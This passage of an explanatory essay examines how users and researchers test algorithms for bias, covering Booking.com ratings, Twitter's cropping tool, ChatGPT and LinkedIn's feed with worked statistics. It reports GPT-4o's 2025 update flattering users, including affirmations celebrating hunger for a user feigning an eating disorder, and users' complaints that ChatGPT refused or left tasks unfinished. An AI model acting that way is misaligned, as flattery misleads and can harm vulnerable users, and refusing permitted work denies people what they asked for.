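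Google removed the "gorillas" label and the ability to search for gorillas. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites a *Wired* report that the company never solved the underlying problem, and that the app stopped using the label even for pictures of real gorillas. Removing the label addressed the existence claim, because the app could no longer produce the output Alciné had reported, but it did not fix any other errors the app might have been making with dark-skinned faces.

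### Booking.com's rating floor

Guests found that a hotel's score on Booking.com could not fall below 2.5 out of 10. The site calculated the overall score from guests' ratings of several aspects of their stay. According to ro-che.info's *How manipulates you* (2017), a post on a personal website, each aspect could score 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10, and the overall score was the plain average. A guest who chose the worst option for every aspect therefore gave the hotel 2.5.

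One review came very close to proving that no review could score less than 2.5, although a single example can't usually prove a general claim. The site applied the same fixed formula to every review, and this guest had given the lowest possible answers, so no other combination could produce a lower average. Doubters could also check for themselves, as one Twitter user invited them to: "Try reviewing & see."

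The floor raised the scores of bad hotels most. If the four options had been spread evenly between 0 and 10, a hotel with the worst possible ratings would have scored 0 instead of 2.5, and a hotel that scored 6.25 would have scored 5. A hotel with perfect ratings would have scored 10 on either scale. A traveller who assumed that scores started at zero would therefore have thought the worst hotels were better than they were.

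Guests told others about Booking.com's minimum score in their reviews. *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) describes reviewers who discussed the rating system instead of the hotel and tried to work out how the algorithm calculated the score and correct for it. According to Shen and colleagues, a researcher who had also noticed the minimum as an ordinary user then ran a formal audit, which provided stronger evidence of it. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

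Some guests suspected that Booking.com had deliberately skewed its scores to make poor and middling hotels look better. The minimum score of 2.5 could not prove this. As ro-che.info notes, ratings on the internet almost never start at zero, and star ratings usually run from one to five. The post adds that the site could have used 1, 4, 7 and 10 if it had wanted four steps ending at 10. That makes the choice of 2.5 look odd, but it is not evidence of a motive. Testing whether Booking.com rated hotels more generously than its competitors did would require scores for the same hotels on several sites.

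### Why chatbots are harder to check

Twitter's cropping tool and Booking.com's formula always gave the same result for the same input. Chatbots usually generate their replies partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and an alarming one the next. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 5% of the time. A sceptic who repeats the question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it, and may wrongly conclude that the original report was false. Someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once, and could then post that one answer without mentioning the others.

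A chatbot's replies can also depend on the user's preferences and earlier conversations, as Cha (2026) points out in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*. Auditors typically test chatbots with single prompts and no memory, and Cha argues that they therefore miss harms that build up over a long series of exchanges. Users have those long exchanges, which is a good reason to listen to them. However, Cha's position paper does not measure how many harms the usual tests miss.

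The same dependence on history makes users' reports harder to verify. A user can instruct a chatbot to say something outrageous, crop the instruction out of the screenshot and post the rest. Honest users can also mislead people if the chatbot is drawing on a preference they set months ago and have forgotten. A chatbot can produce almost any sentence if someone asks for it in the right way, so the fact that it produced a particular sentence once means little. An existence claim about a chatbot is useful only if it includes the conditions, such as an ordinary question asked in a new conversation with no special instructions.

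Screenshots are also easy to fake. Anyone can change the text of a web page in an ordinary browser and take a picture of the result. A screen recording of the whole conversation or a link to a copy on the developer's own site is somewhat harder to fake, but may not include the user's settings. Outsiders can ask several strangers to repeat the test, which works well for common faults but not for rare ones. The developer can verify more, because it may have a record of the conversation and knows which version of the model produced it.

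### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI did confirm what users were reporting about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, and users soon complained that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them and agree with nearly anything they said. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT supplied some that celebrated hunger, according to a Bloomberg report that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises. The reply was disturbing, but the user had asked for affirmations, and the test did not show whether the previous version would have answered differently.

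OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and thanked everyone who had "spoken up about this". On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it admitted that it had not caught the problem before release and went through its tests one by one.

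OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

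Although the people in OpenAI's A/B test were real users, the company judged their reactions by approval ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use. A flattering answer can do well on all of these, whereas people who posted complaints online could say in their own words what was wrong. The flattery can't have been very rare, because users ran into it within days, so a modest number of tests would probably have revealed it if they had measured the right thing.

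User feedback had probably contributed to the fault as well. When OpenAI trains a model, it scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. People may well have approved of individual flattering answers and still objected to a chatbot that flattered them constantly.

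The public complaints were part of the evidence behind the withdrawal, but OpenAI's account does not show that they forced the decision. OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early use and "internal signals, including user feedback", and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It did not say how much of this feedback came from public posts rather than the feedback buttons in ChatGPT.

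Late that Sunday, before it began to withdraw the update, OpenAI also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users do not normally see them. Someone who tried on Monday to repeat a result from Saturday was therefore testing a chatbot with different instructions, and could easily have concluded that the original screenshot was fake.

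The main complaint was that the update had made ChatGPT more flattering. Screenshots of the new version alone could not prove this, however many people posted them, because the claim compared two versions. OpenAI had both versions and records of how they behaved, and it confirmed that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", though it did not vouch for any particular screenshot.

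## Sampling and statistical strength

Over one weekend in September 2020, Twitter users posted many previews in which the cropping tool had chosen a white face over a Black one. The posts provided the many cases that a comparison claim needs, but they were not a fair sample of what the tool did. Users had decided whether to test it, which pictures to try and whether to post the results, and each decision could bias the public record towards the result they expected.

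### Who tests and what they try

Li and colleagues trace the wave of tests of Twitter's cropping tool to Madland's thread, so most testers probably knew in advance which result would count as a discovery. They also tended to look for the same few things. According to Twitter, users pointed to pictures in which the tool had chosen white people over Black people, or men over women. The company's later audit found broadly the same racial preference, but it also found that the tool favored women over men, and that this preference was twice as large as the one for white people. The users' examples of the tool choosing men over women were real, but they were a poor guide to which it usually chose.

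Users also picked their pictures by hand. Hackaday's *Community Testing Suggests Bias in Twitter's Cropping Algorithm* (2020) warned that selection bias probably affected these improvised tests: "Those looking for a problem will be sure to find one". Users chose the layout too. Ordinary photographs of two people rarely have a long white gap like the one in Arcieri's strip, and both faces often fit in the preview. A rate measured on strips therefore doesn't show how often the tool cut somebody out of an everyday post.

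### What happens to the dull results

Suppose a cropping tool has no preference, and users test it 1,000 times with different pairs of faces. It shows the white face 500 times and the Black face 500 times. The users expect the white face, and they post 20% of the results that match this expectation and 2% of the results that contradict it. The public then sees 100 posts in which the tool chose the white face and 10 in which it chose the Black face, so 91% of the visible posts suggest a bias that doesn't exist.

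Nobody in this example has lied or edited a picture. More testing wouldn't help either, because 100,000 tests would produce 10,000 posts on one side and 1,000 on the other. Selective sharing multiplies the true ratio by the ratio of the posting rates:

white posts ÷ Black posts = (white results ÷ Black results) × (20% ÷ 2%).

If users are ten times as likely to post a result when the tool chooses the white face, a tool that chooses each face equally often will appear to favor the white face ten to one. If the tool instead chose the Black face ten times as often, users would post equal numbers of each result and the tool would look fair.

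The total number of tests behind the posts is unknown, and knowing it would not be enough to work out how often the white face won. If the 110 posts came from 1,000 tests, the other 890 results would still be missing, so the white face could have won anywhere from 100 to 990 times. Working out the rate requires all the results, or a random sample of them.

The 20% and 2% figures are invented, and nobody measured the real posting rates in 2020. Sharing can also favour contrary results, because once a claim has spread widely, a picture that contradicts it becomes worth posting, like Merrill's test with four politicians. Readers can often guess which way sharing has distorted the record, but not by how much.

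Journalists can make this mistake too. Gizmodo reported a planned test in which the tool chose Black faces slightly more often than white ones, but set the result aside because of "the sheer volume of evidence to the contrary" from informal experiments. There might have been about as many such posts if the tool had been fair, so they could not outweigh even a small test whose results were all known.

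### The 92-trial test

Vinay Prabhu ran the planned test using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection with standardised position, lighting and expression and a plain white background. He posted pictures pairing white faces with Black ones and recorded which face each preview showed. Gizmodo reported that the previews showed the Black face for 52 of the 92 pictures, and Prabhu confirmed this to VentureBeat, citing "the 40:52 ratio".

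Since the tool had no random element, chance entered only through the choice of faces, and another 92 pictures might have split differently. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the share of Black faces is 52/92, or 56.5%, and the usual approximation gives

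0.565 ± 1.96 × √(0.565 × 0.435 / 92) = 0.565 ± 0.101,

or about 46% to 67%. Since 50% lies well inside this range, the result fits a tool with no preference. Such a tool would produce a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, about one time in four.

The result is also consistent with a slight preference for white faces, because the interval includes a 47% rate of choosing the Black face. However, the 92 pictures are evidence against the kind of strong preference that the viral posts suggested. If the tool had chosen white faces 90% of the time, Prabhu would have seen it choose about 83 white faces instead of 40.

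People soon drew stronger conclusions from the numbers. Prabhu told VentureBeat that some were using the ratio as proof that the tool was not racist, and that he was reconsidering a larger study because it might "embolden apologists". He also doubted on principle that anyone could make cropping unbiased. His worry about apologists was understandable, but if testers abandon studies whose early results could help the other side, the published results also become a selected sample. Yee and colleagues cited the experiment as showing a preference for Black faces. They took this as support for their idea that the tool responds to contrast with the background, but a split of 52 to 40 is too weak for that.

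Hackaday reported a different criticism, that perfectly lit studio portraits on white backgrounds do not look much like the pictures people post. Prabhu had given up some realism to make the faces comparable.

### Twitter's own audit

Yee and colleagues had far more trials. In November 2020 they collected 4,073 photographs of people with Wikipedia pages, along with each person's gender and ethnic group as recorded in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They dropped every group with fewer than 100 photographs, which left 1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women.

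For each of the six possible pairings of the four groups, a program picked one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and compared them as in Twitter's earlier test. It did this 10,000 times. The count included every trial, whatever its outcome, so selective sharing could not affect the percentages.

The gap was largest between white women and Black men, where the tool chose the white woman 63.5% of the time. Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) reports that the tool chose white women over white men 62% of the time and over Black women 57% of the time. It chose white men over Black men 52% of the time. The tool also favoured Black women over Black men, though by less than it favoured white women over white men. In comparisons between Black women and white men, the preference for women conflicted with the preference for white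 people.

Twitter's public summary reported the results as differences from parity, the even split expected if the tool treated both groups alike. The overall difference was 8% in favour of women and 4% in favour of white people. A 4% difference from parity means that the tool chose the white person about 54 times in 100 and the Black person about 46 times, a gap of eight points rather than four.

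With 10,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point on either side of the result (1.96 × √(0.25/10,000) = 0.0098). Chance in the random pairing cannot plausibly explain even the 52% result for white men over Black men.

### How many trials a small preference needs

A preference of 63.5% and one of 52% call for tests of very different sizes. Statisticians plan for this by calculating a test's power, which is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. They often aim for 80%, and count a difference as detected if a fair tool would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. To distinguish a true rate p from 50% under these conventions, the number of trials has to be about

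n = (1.4 / (p − 0.5))².

The 1.4 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% threshold) and 0.84 (for 80% power), multiplied by 0.5, the standard deviation of a single fair trial. The formula gives 108 trials for a true rate of 63.5%, 1,225 for 54%, and about 4,900 for 52%. Halving the true rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of trials because the formula squares that distance.

Ordinary users cannot reliably detect a small preference on their own. If a tool chooses the white face 54% of the time, a user who tries ten different pairs will see a majority of white faces about 48% of the time, compared with about 38% for a fair tool. Ten results are therefore almost no help in telling the two tools apart, although a user who got eight or nine white faces would find the result convincing. With 92 trials, Prabhu had roughly a one in nine chance of detecting a 54% preference.

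The formula also suggests that Twitter's pre-release tests, which found no bias in 200 trials for each pair of groups, could easily have missed the preferences that Yee and colleagues later found. If the true rate was 54% in favour of white faces, 200 trials would have failed to detect it about four times in five. They would have had around a 60% chance of detecting a 58% preference for women. These figures assume that the tool behaved on the earlier test's faces as it later did on the celebrities, which nobody has established.

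Twitter applied the tool to an enormous number of pictures, so a bias too small for any user to notice can still affect many people. Organic audits are worst at detecting this kind of slight but widespread bias, which a company's own large test detects most easily.

### What the margin of error leaves out

Each comparison in Twitter's audit used 10,000 pairs of photographs, though Wired's subheading called the audit "a study of 10,000 images". The program built these pairs by reusing a much smaller set of photographs. The set had only 213 white women, so each of their pictures appeared about 47 times in every comparison that included them. The one-point margin covers how much the result would change if the program drew new pairs from the same photographs, but not how much it would change with different ones.

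A rough calculation suggests that the second uncertainty is larger. If each photograph had a fixed score, the higher score always won, and the photographs were a random sample from a larger collection, the standard formula for comparing two ranked groups would give a margin of about three percentage points for white men against Black men, and nearly five for white women against Black women. The women's 57% would still exceed 50% by more than its margin, but the men's 52% would not.

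The photographs were also not a random sample of what people post on Twitter. The collection reflected what Wikidata's volunteer editors chose to record, and Yee and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata mainly features celebrities from the United States and the rest of the Western world. Black men outnumbered white women in the collection by more than six to one, presumably because editors record some people's ethnic group more often than others'. The program gave both groups in a pairing an equal chance, so these proportions did not bias the percentages directly.

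Yee and colleagues checked whether their method of building the pictures affected the results. Scaling all the photographs to the same height made no real difference over 5,000 trials per comparison. They also had the model score each photograph separately, instead of two together in one picture, and counted the one with the higher maximum score as the winner. This changed the results substantially. The preference for women barely changed, but the preference for white people shrank among women and reversed among men, favoring Black men.

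The scores shifted because the model computes them from the whole picture, so a face's score can rise or fall when another photograph appears beside it. This fits the unproven explanation that contrast with dark backgrounds helped light-skinned faces, since the program added black padding when two pictures differed in height.

Whether the tool prefers white men to Black men therefore depends on the pictures in which the faces appear, even for one fixed collection of faces. Joined pictures come closer to the users' complaint because they make the tool choose between two people in one image, but a joined picture with two unrelated backgrounds still differs greatly from a snapshot of two friends in the same room. Separate scores are more useful for working out why the tool chooses as it does.

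Prabhu and colleagues show how much more the results can vary. They returned to the Chicago Face Database and built 3,000 strips of the same shape as Arcieri's, 500 for each of the six pairings. All the faces had neutral expressions and took up the same amount of space, with a white gap between them. The table shows four of their comparisons beside Twitter's.

| Comparison | Celebrity photographs, 10,000 pairs each | Studio portraits in tall strips, 500 each |
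|---|---|---|
| White women chosen over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |
| White women chosen over white men | 62% | 70% |
| White women chosen over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men chosen over Black men | 52% | 59% |

In the two remaining comparisons, the tool chose Black women over Black men in 269 of 500 strips and over white men in 256 of 500, and both results are consistent with an even split.

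All four preferences in the table have the same direction in both audits, which makes them more credible than either audit could alone. Their sizes differ, however. The same tool's preference for white women over Black women was 57% in one audit, which could reasonably seem slight, and 82% in the other, which could seem overwhelming.

The strips also make the result of the 92-trial test more surprising. The algorithm selected the white face in 1,395 (70%) of the 2,000 strips that paired a white person with a Black person. In Prabhu's earlier 92-trial test, which used portraits from the same database, it selected the white face 43% of the time. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the two tests may have differed in layout or in their mix of men and women. The white background that Yee and colleagues suggested as an explanation evidently does not favour Black faces on its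 own, because the strips had white backgrounds too.

Apple's cropping model, given the same strips, selected Black men over white men by 363 to 137, so the strips did not favour white faces in all cropping software.

Because they could change the outcome so easily, Prabhu and colleagues concluded that a company could choose a set-up to make its product look fair. Users who want to make a product look bad can do the same. An auditor can limit this risk by choosing the pictures and layouts before looking at any results, and then reporting the results for several layouts, including inconvenient ones. Yee and colleagues, for example, reported the version in which the preference among men reversed.

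### Crops on women's bodies

The choice of inputs mattered even more for the complaint that the tool cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. Yee and colleagues randomly selected 100 photographs of men and 100 of women from fairly tall images with more than one area of high saliency. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, and those focused on something else that attracts attention, such as a badge or the number on a sports shirt. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 8%, but not with a tool that routinely cropped such pictures this way.

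Prabhu and colleagues started instead from the users' examples, which were mostly full-length photographs from red-carpet events with company logos all over the backdrop. They gathered 336 similar photographs of women from seven event albums and ran them through Twitter's tool. It centred the crop on the body in 138 of them, or 41%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 46%. The rate was 19% for the 2016 Emmy awards and 79% for that year's ESPYs, which are sports awards. The tool had often selected a logo that happened to be level with the woman's body.

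The two studies are compatible. Prabhu and colleagues deliberately collected the kind of picture that had gone wrong, so their 41% does not estimate the rate for photographs of women in general. They also included no men, who might have fared just as badly in front of the same logos. But an estimate of 3% would have understated the risk for anyone posting a picture from an awards ceremony. The users' examples, though selectively shared, identified a kind of picture that a random sample of celebrities from Wikipedia had mostly missed.

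### Many tests and the December claim

A large crowd can produce striking results by chance. If 1,000 people each try four pairs of faces on a fair tool, about 62 will see it favor the white face every time. About 62 others will see it favor the Black face every time, but they may not think that worth mentioning. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. When there is nothing to find, a single test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in 20, while 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of giving at least one.

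The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Twitter's audit made six main comparisons, so the threshold for each falls from 5% to about 0.8%. Even the 52% result for white men over Black men passes easily, because random pairing would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. A crowd cannot make this correction because nobody knows how many tests its members ran, though someone who states one hypothesis in advance and tests it once doesn't need the correction.

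In December 2023 a user ran a test that was statistically much stronger than most. People had been complaining that ChatGPT was getting lazy, giving short answers or refusing tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional. Some users proposed the "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the idea unproven.

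Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers in December than in May. He gave the model the same programming task repeatedly, changing only whether the system prompt gave the month as May or December. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his website, Lynch reported 477 answers for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. By a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries.

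Multiple comparisons can hardly explain that figure. Lynch could have picked other months, tasks or measures of laziness, and many other users were testing their own ideas, but his result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 200,000 tests.

Others nevertheless had trouble reproducing Lynch's result. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, an article by the Ximalaya Technology Team, engineers at a Chinese audio company, reports that one repeat with 80 answers for each month failed. That repeat was too small to refute the result. Lynch's figures imply that the length of an answer typically differed from the average by around 630 characters. If the true difference between the months was 212 characters, as he had measured, the repeat had only about a 57% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 140 answers for each month, and more if Lynch had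 overestimated the difference.

The larger weakness was that all 954 of Lynch's answers responded to a single programming task. They provided a precise estimate for that task but not for any other, much as Twitter's 10,000 pairs provided a precise estimate for one collection of photographs. Running the same prompt another thousand times would have narrowed the margin of error without fixing this. Using fifty tasks, with ten May answers and ten December answers per task, would have required about as many answers and tested a general claim about the model much better.

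Even if the date in the prompt did shorten answers by 5%, it would explain little of what users had noticed. They said that ChatGPT was refusing work or leaving it unfinished, and the Ximalaya engineers date the complaints from OpenAI's developer event on 6 November, several weeks before December.

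## Experimental control

Experimental control means changing one thing, keeping everything else the same, and finding out what would have happened without the change. A confounder is a difference between the compared cases, other than the suspected cause, that could explain the result. Rob Lynch's test of ChatGPT was well controlled because only the month differed between his prompts.

Twitter users could control much about their tests, for instance by swapping the two faces in a picture. Control is much harder on a social feed because nobody can publish a post twice to the same readers under the same conditions. The second time, some readers have already seen the post, and it competes with different posts.

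In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn set the gender on their profiles to male and compared the audience for their posts before and after. Several reported that their audience had multiplied. The increases were probably real, but most of the women had also changed other things, and LinkedIn was changing at the time.

### One text from four people

The trend grew out of an earlier test by two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans. Gallop told the *Washington Post* that her impressions, the number of times LinkedIn showed her posts, "fell off a cliff" in 2025 (Telford, *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*). That summer, she and Evans asked two men to publish the same text as them at the same time. *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?* (Davis, 2025) reports that the women had more than 150,000 followers combined and the men about 9,400. Gallop's post reached 801 people,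 and one of the men's reached 10,408.

Posting the same text at the same time ruled out two explanations, that Gallop's post was dull and that she had posted on a quiet day. But besides gender, the participants also differed in their contacts, their histories on the site and perhaps in how often their followers logged in.

The follower counts make the gap look larger than it was. Gallop reached less than 1% of her followers, while the man reached more people than followed him because LinkedIn also shows posts to people who don't follow the author. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, a paper by LinkedIn engineers, describes a system that uses a member's interests to find 2,000 candidate posts by authors the member doesn't follow. An author's reach therefore depends partly on how many non-followers the system selects their posts for, and a large following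 gathered over 20 years does not guarantee a large audience.

Gallop also ran the test because her reach was unusually low, so almost anyone not chosen for low reach would have compared well with her. With only two women and two men, the men would take the top two places one time in six even if gender made no difference. Evans writes in a petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, that the experiment "wasn't designed to test gender", because she and Gallop were already sure about that. They wanted to investigate the collapse in their reach.

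Large gaps between copies of the same text are common on at least one other site. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, studied Bluesky, where anyone can publish a feed that ranks posts by its own rules. They saved the top 50 posts from public feeds about every ten minutes and found 64,853 sets of identical posts by different authors, posted within two hours of one another. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. Authors whose posts the feed had shown before tended to do better. When a newcomer to a feed had more followers than such an author, the newcomer's copy still ranked lower 74% of the time.

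These results show that an author with more followers can easily do worse than one with fewer when both post the same words. An auditor would need to see the same gap in performance across many pairs of men and women before suspecting that gender was the cause. The results don't explain what happened to Gallop, who was not new to LinkedIn. Most of the duplicates on Bluesky were also things like news headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

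### Before and after the switch

The women who changed their own profiles avoided the problem of comparing different people, since each kept her own career, contacts and followers, but they had to compare results from different times.

Megan Cornish, a mental health professional with more than 50,000 followers, had been puzzling over her falling reach for months. In November she changed her pronouns and asked ChatGPT to make her content more "male coded". It removed words such as "communicator" and added phrases about "driving ethical growth". Within a week her impressions had quadrupled, according to Telford. Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn are changing their account to 'male'* says her views rose by 400%, which would make them five times as high.

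Her post about the result went viral, and others copied the test. The table lists some of their results, taken from Hinchliffe's *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025), Sifted's *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (2025), Davis, and an AFP report that Mathrubhumi carried.

| User | Reported change to the profile | Reported result | Source |
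|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Jo Dalton | Pronouns | Reach up 244% | Mathrubhumi |
| Marilynn Joyner | Gender setting | Impressions up 238% within a day | Davis |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting; same name, pronouns and picture | Impressions up 914% in two weeks | Sifted |

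Cass Cooper, a Black writer and inclusion strategist, suspected that the white women repeating Cornish's test were ignoring race. She made her profile look like a white man's, and her reach fell sharply instead of rising. It fell further when she posted as a Black man. Like the other tests, hers was a before-and-after comparison, which can't establish how LinkedIn treats race or gender. But if her figures are right, appearing male does not raise everyone's reach.

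Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments about the trend and found women and men who had seen no meaningful change. Sifted reports that some men who set their profiles to female lost engagement, while others noticed little or no difference.

### What else changed

Cornish changed her pronouns and her wording together, so her result could not show which change mattered. Wording is a plausible cause. According to RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, Tim Jurka, a vice president of engineering at LinkedIn, wrote in August 2025 that the ranking system considers the author's professional identity, including experience, skills and profile content. A profile about driving growth might therefore reach different readers from one about communication, whatever the author's gender.

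Rachel Maron, co-founder of an AI company, reposted material without changing the wording. It had previously received fewer than 150 impressions, but after she removed her pronouns and then set her gender to male, it received 30,717, more than 200 times as many. Something else must have contributed to a jump of that size, even if the gender setting played a part. If the setting alone had this effect on everyone, men's posts would get about 200 times the audience of comparable women's posts, which nobody alleges.

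The timing of a switch can also create an apparent gain. Suppose a woman's posts reach 500, 1,000 or 3,000 people a week, each equally likely, and no change to her profile affects this. Her average is 1,500. If she switches after a week of 500, she can expect 1,500 the following week, a rise of 200%. One in three women who switch after such a week would see a rise of 500%, and they would have the most reason to post about it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

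Swings of this size occur on LinkedIn. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* compares two consecutive posts, one with 28,873 impressions and the other with 181,026, more than six times as many. The post with fewer impressions received more reactions, comments and reposts.

Regression to the mean explains a recovery from a bad week better than a recovery from a bad year. Cornish and Joyner both described months of decline, and if their typical reach had fallen, luck alone would not have restored it just as they switched. But some weeks are worse than others even during a long decline, and a user is more likely to try something drastic after a worse week.

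Another problem is that Ferguson compared one day with seven. Suppose someone publishes once a week, and each post gets 940 impressions on its first day and 10 on each of the next six. The daily average is 143, so the first day of each new post is 558% above the previous week's average. If Ferguson used a daily average and posted during her 24 hours as Luke, this effect could account for part of her 818%. She could have avoided the problem by comparing the first 24 hours of several posts before the switch with the first 24 hours of several posts after it.

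LinkedIn had also changed its feed. In an August post, Jurka said that the company had "more recently" brought in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help choose posts. Cornish herself suspected a change of algorithm in the previous six to twelve months. LinkedIn also said that members were posting 15% more than a year earlier, which meant more competition for readers. The effects on individual authors varied. A data scientist told Davis that her impressions and her husband's had both fallen from thousands to a few hundred. One man's engagement had dropped by about half, while another man's reach had more than doubled.

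A new algorithm introduced before the tests could explain the decline in reach that prompted them, but it could not easily explain a rise that began on the day of the switch. LinkedIn would have had to change the algorithm again at about the same time to cause that rise. Companies often make such changes without announcing them, and a woman who sees only her own figures can't tell whether everyone else's reach also rose that week.

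The tests also gave people something interesting to post about. Dalton announced her result wearing a stick-on moustache. Such a post might do well under any gender setting, and the new followers it attracts may see the author's other posts. Brandeis Marshall, a data ethics consultant, told Davis that joining a viral trend can increase engagement, and that some participants were posting for the first time in a long while, which the algorithm may have rewarded. Enterprise Nation's *Is LinkedIn's algorithm rewarding "male-coded" content?* raises the possibility that editing a profile by itself increases the reach of posts.

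Finally, the participants were not isolated from one another, so one participant's treatment could affect another's result, which statisticians call interference. Cornish's post drew hundreds of comments and inspired other women to try the switch, so earlier tests helped create the audience for later ones. Posts also compete for space in the same feeds. Suppose two women each normally get 1,000 impressions, and one takes 100 from the other by switching. Comparing them would show 1,100 against 900, a 22% advantage, although the switch gained her only 10%. If both switched, neither would gain anything in this example.

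Taylor and Ranger ran the cleanest of these tests, because each reported changing only the gender setting. Taylor also had evidence from outside LinkedIn's own counter. AFP reported that unique visitors to her newsletter rose 161% from the previous week, so the larger audience evidently included real people. But neither woman could know what her reach would have been that week without the change.

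### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, responded in a blog post on 20 November 2025 that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. She wrote that staff had tested "a number of these posts and comparisons" and found that, although the posts received different levels of engagement, "their distribution was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". She also wrote that an unequal result in a side-by-side comparison does not automatically imply bias. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes her at length.

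That last point is correct, and only LinkedIn can check what data its ranking system uses, so its answer on the gender setting deserves some weight. But Jain did not give the number of posts, a method or any results that an outsider could check. LinkedIn later told Sifted that it regularly evaluates its systems "across millions of posts", including for gender disparities, but again gave no figures.

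Her reply also did not rule out indirect bias. A system can ignore the gender setting and still favour a writing style that more men use, or learn from readers who click on men's posts more often.

By early December 2026, no independent, controlled test of the gender switch on LinkedIn's feed seems to have appeared. The closest systematic audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, examined how candidates of different genders and races rank in recruiters' searches. Talent Search has a different purpose from the feed. Individual users have continued to experiment. In *Manning up on LinkedIn*, for example, Hite (2026) describes making several changes to her own profile after reading about Cornish.

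Anyone who repeated the test now would be testing a different system. In March 2026 LinkedIn described how it had rebuilt the feed, replacing a collection of separate tools for finding posts (PPC Land, *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking*, 2026). In November it explained a further model that uses numerical summaries from a language model to suggest posts from people a member does not follow (Hutchinson, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, 2026). A result on the new feed, fair or unfair, would not show whether the 2025 feed was fair.

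### Setting, wording or readers

Participants in the trend often spoke of "the algorithm favouring men", but this could mean at least three things. LinkedIn might use the gender setting when it ranks posts. It might favour wording that people associate with men. Or readers might respond better to posts they believe a man wrote, which might lead the algorithm to show those posts to more people.

Changing the setting alone tests only the first of these. As Social Media Today points out, some women kept their names and pictures, so readers had no new identity to respond to. If gains like Taylor's and Ranger's held up in a controlled test, they would directly contradict LinkedIn's denial.

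The product strategist whom Davis calls Michelle changed her gender and her name, to Michael, and at the same time adopted the simpler, more direct style she used when ghostwriting posts for her husband. Her impressions rose by 200%. She concluded that the system was not "explicitly sexist" but treated a style associated with women as a sign of lower value. This folk theory is reasonable, but her test could not distinguish it from the other two explanations. To test it, she could have published in both styles under her own name, several times each and in random order.

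Carol Kulik, a professor at the University of South Australia who studies workplaces, finds the wording explanation likely because business language is "very male". She also describes research in which people rated the same work more highly when they thought a man had produced it, which supports the explanation based on readers. Sarah Dean, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks the algorithm may just amplify existing signals. If readers have long responded more to a certain style, a system trained on their behaviour could promote posts in that style before any reader has seen them. The explanations can therefore all be true, and one can lead to another.

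Engagement figures can partly test whether readers liked posts more because they seemed to come from a man. If so, reactions and comments per impression should rise. Michelle's impressions tripled while her engagement rose by only 27%, so her engagement per impression fell by more than half. Ranger's engagement rose by 1,100% and her impressions by 914%, so her rate rose by about 18%, though readers still saw her own name and picture. Neither result is conclusive, because a post that reaches many more people usually reaches more strangers, who may be less inclined to react.

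### A better test with volunteers

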